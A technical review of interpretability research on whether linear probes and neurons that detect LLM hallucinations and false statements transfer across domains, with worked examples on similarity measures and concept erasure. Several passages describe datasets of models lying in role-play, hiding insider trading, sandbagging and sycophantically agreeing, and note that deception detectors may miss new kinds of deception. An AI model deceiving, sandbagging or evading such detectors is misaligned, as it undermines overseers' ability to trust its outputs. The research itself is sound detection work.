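Results for individual combinations of model and domain should be read cautiously, because the test sets contain only 26 to 264 answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on finance, the within-domain AUROC is 0.890 in Vaddi and Vaddi's main table but 0.662 in their robustness checks. The averages across all 30 combinations are much closer, at 0.783 and 0.793.

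The scoring of neurons may also matter. Gao and colleagues' CETT score divides the length of a neuron's output vector by the length of the layer's total output. The formula that Vaddi and Vaddi print has no such division:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = a_j\,\|w_j\|_2$$

Here $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ is the vector of weights that carry it into the residual stream. Under this formula, a neuron whose output vector has length 0.3 scores 0.3 whether the layer's total output has length 6 or 12. Gao and colleagues' version would give 0.05 and 0.025. If code produces larger layer outputs than trivia questions do, the unnormalised scores will be larger on code for reasons unrelated to errors.

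Multiplying every score by the same factor would not change how a probe ranks the answers, so AUROC would stay the same. Different factors in different layers could change the ranking and make transfer look worse than it is. But Vaddi and Vaddi say that they follow Gao and colleagues' procedure, so they may have done the division and only left it out of the printed formula.

### Three explanations for the gap

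One of the three explanations Vaddi and Vaddi offer is that models store knowledge by domain. Earlier work identified "knowledge neurons", and suppressing them stops a model from stating particular facts. H-neurons might be the same kind of neuron, observed when recall fails, in which case they would differ by domain because the knowledge does.

The signal might also be organised by domain because models reason differently in different domains, for instance by applying precedents in law and tracing what a program does in code. Hallucination would then be a fault in the circuit used for the domain in question.

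The remaining explanation is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model might be overconfident about law and underconfident about science, and the probes might be detecting these mismatches while hallucination arises the same way in both domains.

They favour the first two because some transferred probes score far below 0.5, whereas they should score about 0.5 if the domains merely had unrelated calibration errors. Transfer between law and science also looks more like the result of a shared reasoning circuit than an accident of calibration.

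The argument from below-chance scores is weakened by the fact that differences in calibration can also reverse a signal. Suppose a neuron is more active when the model is confident. In a domain where confident answers are usually right, a probe for hallucination will give that neuron a negative weight. In a domain where the model is often confidently wrong, the same neuron will be more active on errors. A probe trained on the first domain will then rank answers backwards in the second, even though the neuron tracks confidence in both.

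The transfer between law and science is evidence against storage by subject, since case law and school science have few facts in common. Vaddi and Vaddi therefore suggest that the signal may be organised by type of reasoning, with law and science grouped together because both apply rules to particular cases. Their results only partly support this. In Nemotron and Qwen, the law probe did better on morality (0.779 and 0.747) than on science (0.582 and 0.660), although Vaddi and Vaddi class moral judgement as a different kind of reasoning. The law and science tests, CaseHOLD and ARC-Challenge, are also the only multiple-choice tests among the six, so their shared format could explain the transfer.

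All three explanations assume that different domains involve different neurons, and the evidence for that is indirect. Vaddi and Vaddi infer it from the failure of probes to transfer between domains. They report neuron overlap only between probes trained on the same domain with different random seeds, and the Jaccard score averages only 0.467. Asking a model to reason step by step also changes which neurons are selected. On trivia, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi 3.5 mini. Since the selection changes this much within one domain, different selections in two domains would be weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Cavus and colleagues found no neurons in common between their probes for biomedical and Wikipedia questions, yet each probe performed better than chance on the other domain.

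### Directions in the residual stream

Since different neurons can contribute to the same direction, a shared signal might still exist in the residual stream. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had already looked for one there in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten datasets, including trivia, film roles, arithmetic, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Like Gao and colleagues, they read the activations at the tokens that state the answer. On TriviaQA, a probe for Mistral 7B Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.85 at these tokens, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response.

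Then they tested each probe on the other nine datasets, counting a reversed ranking as a success, so that an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. Most scores were above 0.5, which seems to support a general signal, but the transferred probes rarely beat a baseline that needs no training. The baseline measures confidence by the lowest logit among the answer tokens. A logit is the raw score a model gives each candidate token before turning the scores into probabilities.

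Probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, namely among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and film roles) and among three tests of common sense and inference. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode truthfulness in many "skill-specific" ways, and that earlier work may have overstated the case for a universal encoding.

Comparing probes with the baseline shows whether a probe is worth training, but it is weaker evidence about what the model encodes. The model computes its logits from the residual stream, so any information the logits carry about errors must also be in the stream, and this information predicts errors to some degree across several datasets. The result is therefore compatible with a modest general signal alongside skill-specific ones. Winobias, one of the pronoun tests, is good evidence for the skill-specific signals. In Mistral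 7B Instruct, a probe trained on Winobias scored 0.92, while the baseline scored 0.53, barely above guessing.

To find out why probes fail to transfer between datasets, Azizian and colleagues trained L2 probes on seven datasets: four of general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, NQ, SimpleQA and SQuAD), one of biomedical questions (BioASQ) and two of mathematics problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). The probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but less well between those three and BioASQ or the mathematics sets.

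Each probe has a weight vector $\theta$, so they could compare the directions themselves by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \frac{\theta_A^\top\theta_B}{\|\theta_A\|\,\|\theta_B\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets and above 0.7 for the pair TriviaQA and NQ, which transferred well. Over all the pairs, the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59.

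Azizian and colleagues call the probes nearly orthogonal and treat this as the cause of failed transfer. Both claims are somewhat stronger than the results support. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so probes with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 are far more similar than chance would produce. The correlation of 0.59 between similarity and transfer means that similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

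Cosine similarity also gives every direction equal weight, although activations vary much more along some directions than others. Two probes that differ mainly along directions in which the activations hardly vary will rank answers in much the same way despite a low cosine.

They repeated the comparison with L1 probes, which use only some of the 3,584 entries of the residual stream. Most pairs of probes shared under 15% of their entries, while the TriviaQA and NQ probes shared over 30%. This fits the cosine results but adds little to them, because the L1 penalty selects somewhat arbitrarily among correlated entries.

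Finally, they plotted the activations in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. The points clustered mainly by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. This shows that task differences dominate the activations, but it is not evidence against a general signal. In the model that Bürger and colleagues proposed for true and false statements, each dataset has its own average activation $\mu_i$, and all datasets share the same truth direction. Activations that fit this model would also cluster by dataset. The distance between clusters would not lower a probe's AUROC within a dataset, since changing $\mu_i$ moves every score in that dataset by the same amount.

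BioASQ's isolation seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that trivia probes transfer to it. But Gao and colleagues compared their probes with ones built on randomly chosen neurons, whereas Azizian and colleagues compared theirs with a probe trained on the target dataset. Cavus and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 4B illustrate the difference, where their BioASQ probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 91.6%, against 71.0% for Gao and colleagues' trivia probe. Cavus and colleagues' test was probably easier, since they kept only questions the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times and counted refusals as wrong. Even so, a gap of 20 points suggests that trivia probes miss some of the signal for biomedical errors.

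### Training on several tasks at once

For each of their seven datasets, Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on the other six. On the held-out dataset, it did much worse than a probe trained on that dataset, even though training on several datasets should make a probe less reliant on the quirks of any one.

They then asked whether some better combination of the six directions would have worked. They restricted the probe to weighted sums of the six separate probes,

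$$\theta_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\,\theta_i$$

and fitted the weights $\alpha_i$ to the seventh task. The result still fell short of an unrestricted probe, so part of the direction for the seventh task lies outside the space that the other six span. That space has only 6 of the 3,584 dimensions, though, and a direction could easily lie partly outside it while still sharing a component with all six.

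Azizian and colleagues trained a more flexible detector on the six tasks. It combined 16 small neural networks with a gate that learned which network to use for each input. It did no better than a linear probe trained on the same data, even when they tuned the detector's settings on the target task.

When they included all seven tasks in the training data, a single linear probe came close to the seven separate ones. Simply adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about as well. To see why it might, write the combined probe's score for an answer from task $j$ as

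$$\theta^\top h = \theta_j^\top h + \sum_{i\neq j}\theta_i^\top h$$

The sum works if the other six probes do little to disturb the ranking on task $j$. Azizian and colleagues take the sum's success as further evidence that the directions are nearly orthogonal. It also means that a single detector can work on every dataset used to train it without using a general signal, as long as it contains a separate part for each dataset. Testing whether a detector uses a general signal therefore requires a task left out of training.

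Six training tasks may be too few to test the general view fairly, since Liu and colleagues' probe transferred much better after training on 41 datasets than on one. But examples from the target datasets still improved the probe, as the domain view would predict.

Azizian and colleagues measured the practical effect of poor transfer using conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a cut-off so that no more than a chosen share of wrong answers passes as right. They set the limit at 30% and tested on a task not used in training.

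| Method | Wrong answers that passed (mean) | Wrong answers that passed (80th percentile) | Right answers that passed (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cut-off | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Version for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The 80th percentile is taken over runs and test tasks, so with the ordinary cut-off, at least 69% of wrong answers passed in the worst fifth of cases. Only the version designed for several tasks stayed reliably under the limit, and it rejected about three-quarters of right answers to do so. Changing the cut-off does not change how a probe ranks answers, so if the probe ranks them badly on a new task, staying under the limit requires rejecting nearly all of them.

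### Sparse autoencoder features

SAE features might divide by subject more cleanly than neurons, since each is meant to correspond to one concept. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest repeating their test on SAE features. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have identified uncertainty features separately in each subject and checked whether they are the same across subjects.

The study closest to this view is *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, which uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options, which is highest when the model rates them equally likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, 700 features were more active on uncertain answers than on confident ones when both were correct.

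But this comparison pools all the subjects. If the model is less certain about law than about geography, a feature that is active on any legal text could be mistaken for an uncertainty feature. The study acknowledges that its features may also reflect domain or difficulty. Features linked to both uncertainty and error kept some of their effect on two other multiple-choice tests, so they are not specific to MMLU. MMLU labels each question by subject, so the search could be repeated within each subject without new data.

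Two other SAE studies do not compare subjects. In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026) looked for pairs of features in Gemma 2 2B that tend not to be active together, and found that this rivalry was stronger on questions to which the model gave varied answers. All the questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions about named entities. Harshavardhan used a single dataset to keep differences in domain and format out of the comparison.

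In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) ranked features in Gemma 2 9B by how much each raised the logit of a wrong answer relative to the right one, then trained a single probe on the highest-ranked features. They intended the probe to catch different types of error, such as wrong numbers and swapped names, and did not sort the features by subject. They trained it on HaluEval, a set of hallucinated and factual answers, and it also worked on TriviaQA. Both datasets cover general knowledge.

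## The view that general and domain-specific directions coexist

A probe trained on trivia may fail on law even if the two domains share a signal, because it may have relied on features specific to trivia. Ying and colleagues argue that researchers have been too quick to treat such failures as evidence of separate signals. They propose that the residual stream contains truth directions ranging from fully general to domain-specific, including some that work only within a group of related domains. A probe trained on a single domain combines whichever of these directions help on its training data.

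If general and domain-specific directions coexist, both earlier views can be partly right. This could explain why Bürger and colleagues found a direction that works across topics while Vaddi and Vaddi found that most transfers between domains fail. But the hypothesis is consistent with both good and poor transfer, so Ying and colleagues also tried to isolate each kind of direction.

### Five types of truth and two types of lying

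Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They collected true and false statements of five types:

| Type of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

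Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote the first four sets, with about 1,200 statements in each. It wrote true claims, then made each one false by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. For example, "Peter Pan can fly" became "Peter Pan cannot fly", and Captain America's real name became Tony Stark. This variety makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting the word "not". The ethical set has 4,000 short examples from ETHICS, the dataset Vaddi and Vaddi used for moral judgements.

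For the first four types, the prompt asked the model for a fact, and Ying and colleagues inserted one of the prepared statements as the model's reply. They then averaged the activations over that statement's tokens. The model was therefore processing text presented as its own answer that it had not generated.

Sycophantic lying means changing an answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then asked them again with the biography of an invented expert who favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the expert's option, they counted the new answer as a lie. For comparison, they kept the question and biography the same but had the expert favour the model's original answer. Llama switched to the expert's option 8.5% of the time, and less often when its initial confidence was high.

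In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so a true one counts as the lie. Because the labels are the reverse of literal truth, a perfect detector of false statements would score an AUROC of 0 on this set, while a perfect detector of departures from the user's expectations would score 1.

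They also included three sets from earlier research in which the model itself deceives, by lying in a role-play, concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging).

### Transfer and joint training

Ying and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on each set and tested it on the others.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
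| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The types of truth | Either lying set | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The types of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains jointly | Each domain | Close to the best single-domain probe |

Probes trained on any of the five types of truth worked well on the other four, and on some of the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 and the probe's settings to maximise transfer among the five types, which slightly inflates those scores but does not explain the probes' failures on lying.

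The expectation-inverted probe's score of 0.28 means that it ranked ordinary statements partly backwards, as expected if it had learned to recognise literal truth, since its training labels marked true statements as lies. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55 when the prompt asked for dishonesty, which means that they tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectations in that setting.

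Training a single probe on all the domains removed most of these failures. The probe did well on each domain, including both types of lying. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist and that probes trained on one domain had failed to find them.

This conclusion is only partly secure, because a joint probe, like the sum of Azizian and colleagues' seven probes, can succeed without any shared signal. Suppose ten domains have perpendicular truth directions, and in each domain the averages for true and false statements are 10 standard deviations apart along that domain's direction. A probe trained on one domain has an AUROC of 0.5 on the other nine. If the ten directions are added together to make a single probe, the averages in every domain are still 10 units apart along the combined direction, but noise from all ten directions raises the standard deviation from 1 to $\sqrt{10}\approx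 3.2$. The gap is now about 3.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99 in every domain if the scores are normally distributed.

The good transfer among the five types of truth is stronger evidence of a shared direction, since ten unrelated directions would not produce it. The evidence for a direction common to factual truth and sycophancy comes mainly from a jointly trained probe, which had seen examples of sycophancy. Ying and colleagues accept that their universal directions may be sums of domain-specific ones. They define a truth direction by the information it encodes, whether or not the model uses it, and a sum meets that definition. But if a direction is only a sum, there is no reason to expect a detector built on it to catch kinds of falsehood missing from its training data. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

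### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Azizian and colleagues compared probes using ordinary cosine similarity, which also counts differences along directions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues' data had thousands of such directions, since it had fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

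$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the probes' weight vectors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Ordinary cosine similarity is the special case where $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose activations have only two entries, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 0.01. Probe A has weights (1, 3) and probe B has weights (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is

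$$\frac{1\cdot 1 + 3\cdot(-3)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = -0.8$$

which suggests that the probes nearly contradict each other. The Mahalanobis cosine is

$$\frac{100\cdot 1\cdot 1 + 0.01\cdot 3\cdot(-3)}{100\cdot 1^2 + 0.01\cdot 3^2} = \frac{99.91}{100.09} \approx 0.998$$

The scores are consistent with the second result. An answer with activations (10, 0.1) scores 10.3 on probe A and 9.7 on probe B, and one with activations (−10, 0.1) scores −9.7 and −10.3. The probes weight the second entry with opposite signs, but that entry varies too little to affect the scores much.

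The quantity $w^\top\Sigma w$ is the variance of a probe's scores on the test data, and $w_A^\top\Sigma w_B$ is the covariance between two probes' scores. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same answers. If one probe was trained on the test domain and ranks its answers well, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with the first probe's scores will also rank them well.

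Ying and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis cosine with the transfer AUROC for each pair of datasets. A linear fit accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later worked out why the line is so straight. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within each group. If the two groups are the same size and the scores are normally distributed, then

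$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula compares the probe with the best possible one for the test domain, and it holds when that best probe separates the groups very well. Both quantities rise quickly with $s$ and then level off, and the two curves bend in nearly the same way. The last column of the table gives the AUROC predicted by the straight line $0.5 + \cos_\Sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$.

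| $s$ | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The line fitted well ($R^2$ of at least 0.93) in three models, at several layers and on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, the classification of text by gender and general language tasks. Ordinary cosine similarity fitted much worse, with an $R^2$ as low as 0.06. The Mahalanobis version fitted less well when the reference probe was a difference of averages ($R^2 = 0.79$).

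The fit is not evidence for the spectrum hypothesis, because it holds for gender as well as for truth, and the derivation does not depend on how a model organises its truth directions. It is also not much use for predicting transfer, because computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the test domain, and anyone with those labels could test transfer directly.

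Without the covariances, a low ordinary cosine between two directions is weak evidence that they would rank answers differently. This weakens arguments such as that of Lee and colleagues, who found that the directions from average factual to average hallucinated text had a cosine of only about 0.12 across their datasets, and suggested that different types of hallucination occupy different subspaces.

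### Separating shared directions from specific ones

Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to find both general and domain-specific directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed INLP in *Null It Out* to remove information such as gender from word representations. The method trains a linear probe, ablates (projects out) the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats, so each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

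The adapted version, Stratified INLP, removes the most widely shared directions first:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, project out its direction and repeat. This gave five general directions.
2. Do the same for groups of domains that still share information. This gave three directions for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, and six more for the same group without logical truth.
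3. Train probes on one domain at a time using what remains. This gave four directions for each domain.

The first general direction's accuracy in classifying statements ranged from 0.85 on logical truth to 1.00 on insider trading, and the later general directions also did well in all domains. Each direction from the third step was accurate in its own domain but close to chance in the others. Removing everything the joint probes had found therefore left information about truth in each domain that was of little use in the others.

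The result supports the hypothesis better than transfer scores do, but the third step is bound to favour specificity because the earlier steps have removed shared information from the space it searches. The third step does show that the remaining information is enough for high accuracy. The number of directions counted as general also depends on when the researchers stop looking for them. The main text gives the counts above, whereas the appendix describes a sequence of 5, 3, 4 and 10 shared directions, including three for the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging sets.

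The specific directions may also reflect how each dataset was made. A model that writes false statements about fiction by swapping characters' names may leave traces that false definitions lack. Because each type of truth comes from a single dataset, a probe that detects these traces would look the same as one that detects a special kind of truth. Ying and colleagues removed poor statements by hand and checked that true and false statements were intermixed along the directions of greatest variance. That check rules out large differences but not subtle ones, and they acknowledge that the generated statements may contain spurious features.

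### Erasing one type of truth at a time

Directions shared by only some domains are harder to find with this method, so Ying and colleagues used a different erasure method, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. If true and false statements have the same average activation, they therefore get the same average score, and no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation. The converse also holds, so erasing a concept linearly means making the average activations equal.

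LEACE does this with the smallest possible change to the activations:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average activation. The matrix $W$ whitens the centred activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ picks out the part that is correlated with the label, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that with only two labels, LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened space.

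Five INLP directions need not be five separate signals, because INLP can find more than one direction for a single difference in averages. Suppose the averages of true and false statements differ by 1 in each of two entries, and the second entry is less noisy. The first INLP probe will rely mostly on the second entry. After INLP removes that probe's direction, the first entry still separates the groups, so INLP finds a second direction. LEACE removes the single difference in averages, after which neither entry helps a linear classifier. In an experiment with parts of speech in the language model BERT, Belrose and colleagues found that INLP had not fully erased the concept after removing 360 dimensions, while LEACE erased it by removing 17.

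Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one type of truth from the activations, then retrained probes on every domain and repeated the transfer tests. Probes trained on the erased type fell to chance. Probes trained on the other types kept their near-perfect scores within their own domain, but in transfer they worked on some domains and failed completely on others. Which domains failed depended on both the type erased and the type used for training. If all domains shared only one direction, erasing it in one domain would have affected all of them.

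A probe can score highly within a domain after erasure even if that domain has no direction of its own. Suppose truth shifts activations by (1, 1) in domain E and by (1, 0) in domain B, with equal noise in both entries. B has no direction of its own, because truth shifts only an entry that E also uses. Erasing E's direction removes the component along (1, 1) and leaves B with a shift of (0.5, −0.5), which is shorter but still enough for a probe if the noise is low. High scores after erasure do show that the two domains' shifts are not parallel.

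To summarise the pattern of failures, Ying and colleagues assigned each possible group of domains a capacity, which represents the directions shared by exactly those domains. They assumed that a probe transfers from domain A to domain B only through groups containing both, and that erasing domain E removes every group containing E. They then used an L1 penalty to look for a small set of capacities that would reproduce the scores. The largest capacities went to groups of three to six domains, such as ethical, definitional and logical truth, rather than to the group of all domains or to single domains.

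If this is accurate, most of the spectrum lies in the middle. But the assumption about erasure is strong, because LEACE can leave intact much of what two domains share, as the example of E and B shows. The penalty also favours groups over single domains, since a direction used by six domains adds no more to the penalty than one used by a single domain.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

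Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of several models to test whether post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, contributes to the gap between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, then tested the probes on sycophantic lying.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
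| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probe directions were also more similar in the base versions. A smaller Llama model and two Qwen models showed the same pattern, though in Qwen the difference in similarity appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves the representation of sycophancy away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and that this might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. They did not test whether the change in geometry causes the change in behaviour. Transfer stayed below 0.75 even in the base models, so post-training widened a gap that already existed.

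The same attention heads can write along different directions in the residual stream, so separate directions do not necessarily imply separate mechanisms. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked the attention heads of twelve models by how much their output to the residual stream differs between correct and wrong statements. There was one ranking for sycophancy and one for ordinary true and false statements, and between 40% and 87% of the top heads in one were also top heads in the other. Many of the same heads were also important for agreement with contested opinions, but there they wrote along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors.

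Pandey also reports that a probe restricted to the subspace shared by sycophancy and factual error transferred with an AUROC of 0.83 in Gemma 2 2B, higher than any figure above. When Meta updated Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, sycophancy fell tenfold, but the number of heads in both top-72 lists fell only from 57 to 51. A large change in sycophantic behaviour can thus leave most of this overlap in place.

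### From true and false text to the model's own errors

Like Bürger and colleagues' evidence, most of the evidence for the spectrum concerns whether a given text is true. Llama 3.3 70B has surely learned that Berlin is not the capital of France, so its activations on the claim that it is may reflect recognition of a falsehood, whereas a model that hallucinates may lack the information to recognise its answer as false. The sycophancy, insider-trading, role-play and sandbagging sets use the model's own replies, but in these cases it has a reason to depart from what it would otherwise say. None of the sets isolates the model's uncertainty about its own answer.

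A small test by Lee and colleagues suggests that the difference between ready-made text and a model's own answers matters. With Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and questions from TruthfulQA, detection on ready-made true and false texts reached an AUROC of 0.943. They then took the direction from average true to average false text and applied it to 817 answers the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The test covers one model and one dataset, and a difference of averages is a cruder detector than a trained probe, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings about ready-made text carry over to hallucination.

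Two studies that drew on ETHICS may have reached different results for the same reason. Ying and colleagues' probes for ethical truth transferred well to factual statements, while Vaddi and Vaddi's probes for errors in moral judgement did little better than chance on general knowledge or science. Ying and colleagues labelled whether the text was true, and Vaddi and Vaddi labelled whether the model had answered wrongly. The studies also examined different parts of the model (the residual stream and neurons), so the labels may not be the only reason.

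The domains in the transfer tests are types of truth, not fields of knowledge. Gemini was instructed to mix geography, science, history and other subjects in the empirical set, so the tests don't show whether a direction learned on biology would work on law. The spectrum hypothesis could apply to fields as well, but Ying and colleagues did not test this.

The results also depend on which layer and prompt researchers use. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards, but when tested on negated sentences between layers 4 and 10, it almost always ranked false ones above true ones. In the middle layers it worked on both kinds of sentence. On simple factual tasks, placing the question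 "Is the following correct?" before a statement gave probe directions almost perpendicular to those for the statement alone, though only by ordinary cosine similarity. Ying and colleagues' main results come from a single layer and mostly from one prompt.

Ying and colleagues' statements are also easy to check, and Poulis and colleagues point out that they vary in type of truth but not in difficulty. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed (which cities are in which countries) and made the task harder by requiring the model to count. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about five, while a probe trained on the harder statements scored 0.82.

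All the probes and both erasure methods are linear, and linear erasure can leave information behind. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. A direction that seems specific to one domain after linear erasure may therefore coexist with shared information that a linear probe can't detect.

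## What a failed transfer between domains can show

Vaddi and Vaddi's case for separate domains depends on inferring from poor transfer that the domains use different neurons. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) uses the same inference for the parts of a bibliographic reference. It trains a probe on invented author names and tests it on titles, venues, years and DOIs (codes that identify documents online). It takes an AUROC that stays high as evidence of a common representation, and one near 0.5 as evidence that each part has its own subspace.

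Ying and colleagues reject this inference. They also reject the idea that successful transfer rules out highly specific directions, since the model may have such directions that the probe doesn't use.

### A shared signal that the probe underuses

Suppose two numbers in a model's activations, a shared signal and a local signal, both average 0 on right answers. On wrong answers, the shared signal averages 1 in both domain A and domain B, while the local signal averages 1 in A and −1 in B.

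A probe trained on A gives the shared signal a weight of 1 and the local signal a weight of 2. The average wrong answer in A scores

$$1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 1 = 3$$

and the average wrong answer in B scores

$$1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot(-1) = -1$$

Right answers average 0 in both domains. The probe therefore ranks the answers in B backwards, even though it used a signal that works in both domains.

The probe gives more weight to the local signal because nothing in its training data shows that this signal reverses elsewhere. If the noise in the two signals is independent and normally distributed, the best weight for each is its shift divided by its noise variance. A weight of 2 means the local signal has half the noise variance of the shared one. The table keeps the shared signal's noise variance at 1 and varies the local signal's.

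| Noise variance of local signal | Weight on local signal | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.17 |

The shared signal alone would give an AUROC of 0.76 in both domains in every row. Yet transfer in the second row is exactly at chance, which would be evidence of distinct subspaces under the rule in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. As the local signal gets cleaner, the probe puts more weight on it and less on the shared signal, so it does better on A and worse on B.

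If the training data contained equal numbers of answers from A and B, the effects of the local signal would cancel and the probe would give that signal no weight. The probe would then score 0.76 in both domains, below the 0.89 that a local probe reaches in the third row.

Negated statements are a real case of this. Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction is the shared signal, and their second direction is the local one. On topics left out of the training data, the general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while the second direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German statements, though the training data included neither.

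The example proves only that a shared signal is possible. Transfer to B would also fall below chance if there were no shared signal and the probe relied on the local one. Vaddi and Vaddi's below-chance transfers therefore show that some feature reversed its relation to error, but not whether a shared signal was also present.

### Failure without a local signal

Transfer can also be poor when there is only one signal. Suppose wrong answers raise a shared signal by 1 in both domains, A and B, and the signal's noise variance is 1 in A. In B, the signal also varies with answer length, which raises its noise variance to 9. The AUROC is 0.76 in A and 0.59 in B, although wrong answers have the same effect on the signal in both.

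A probe trained on B might do much better if another part of the activations tracks answer length, because the probe could subtract the effect of length. Its weights would then differ from those of the probe trained on A, so B would appear to have its own error direction.

A failed transfer rules out the strictest version of the general view, that a single signal, equally noisy in every domain, accounts for all of a probe's success. If that view were true, a probe trained on enough answers from A would find the signal and do equally well on B. The failure doesn't show whether the cause is a domain-specific error signal, a quirk of the dataset or a difference in noise.

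After a failed transfer, training a probe on the target domain can show whether the information is there at all. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) runs this check on deception detectors. A probe trained on source data had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on a sandbagging test. Probes trained on the target data, and restricted to 100 principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively.

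The information was therefore present, but the source probe had learned a direction that did not generalise. This result doesn't establish that the tests share a signal either, because a 100-dimensional space has ample room for three unrelated directions, one for each test.

### Why two L1 probes choose different neurons

The L1 penalty causes a further problem for comparing lists of neurons. Zou and Hastie (2005) proved in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that the lasso, which is linear regression with this penalty, has no single best solution if two variables are identical, so it can keep either variable.

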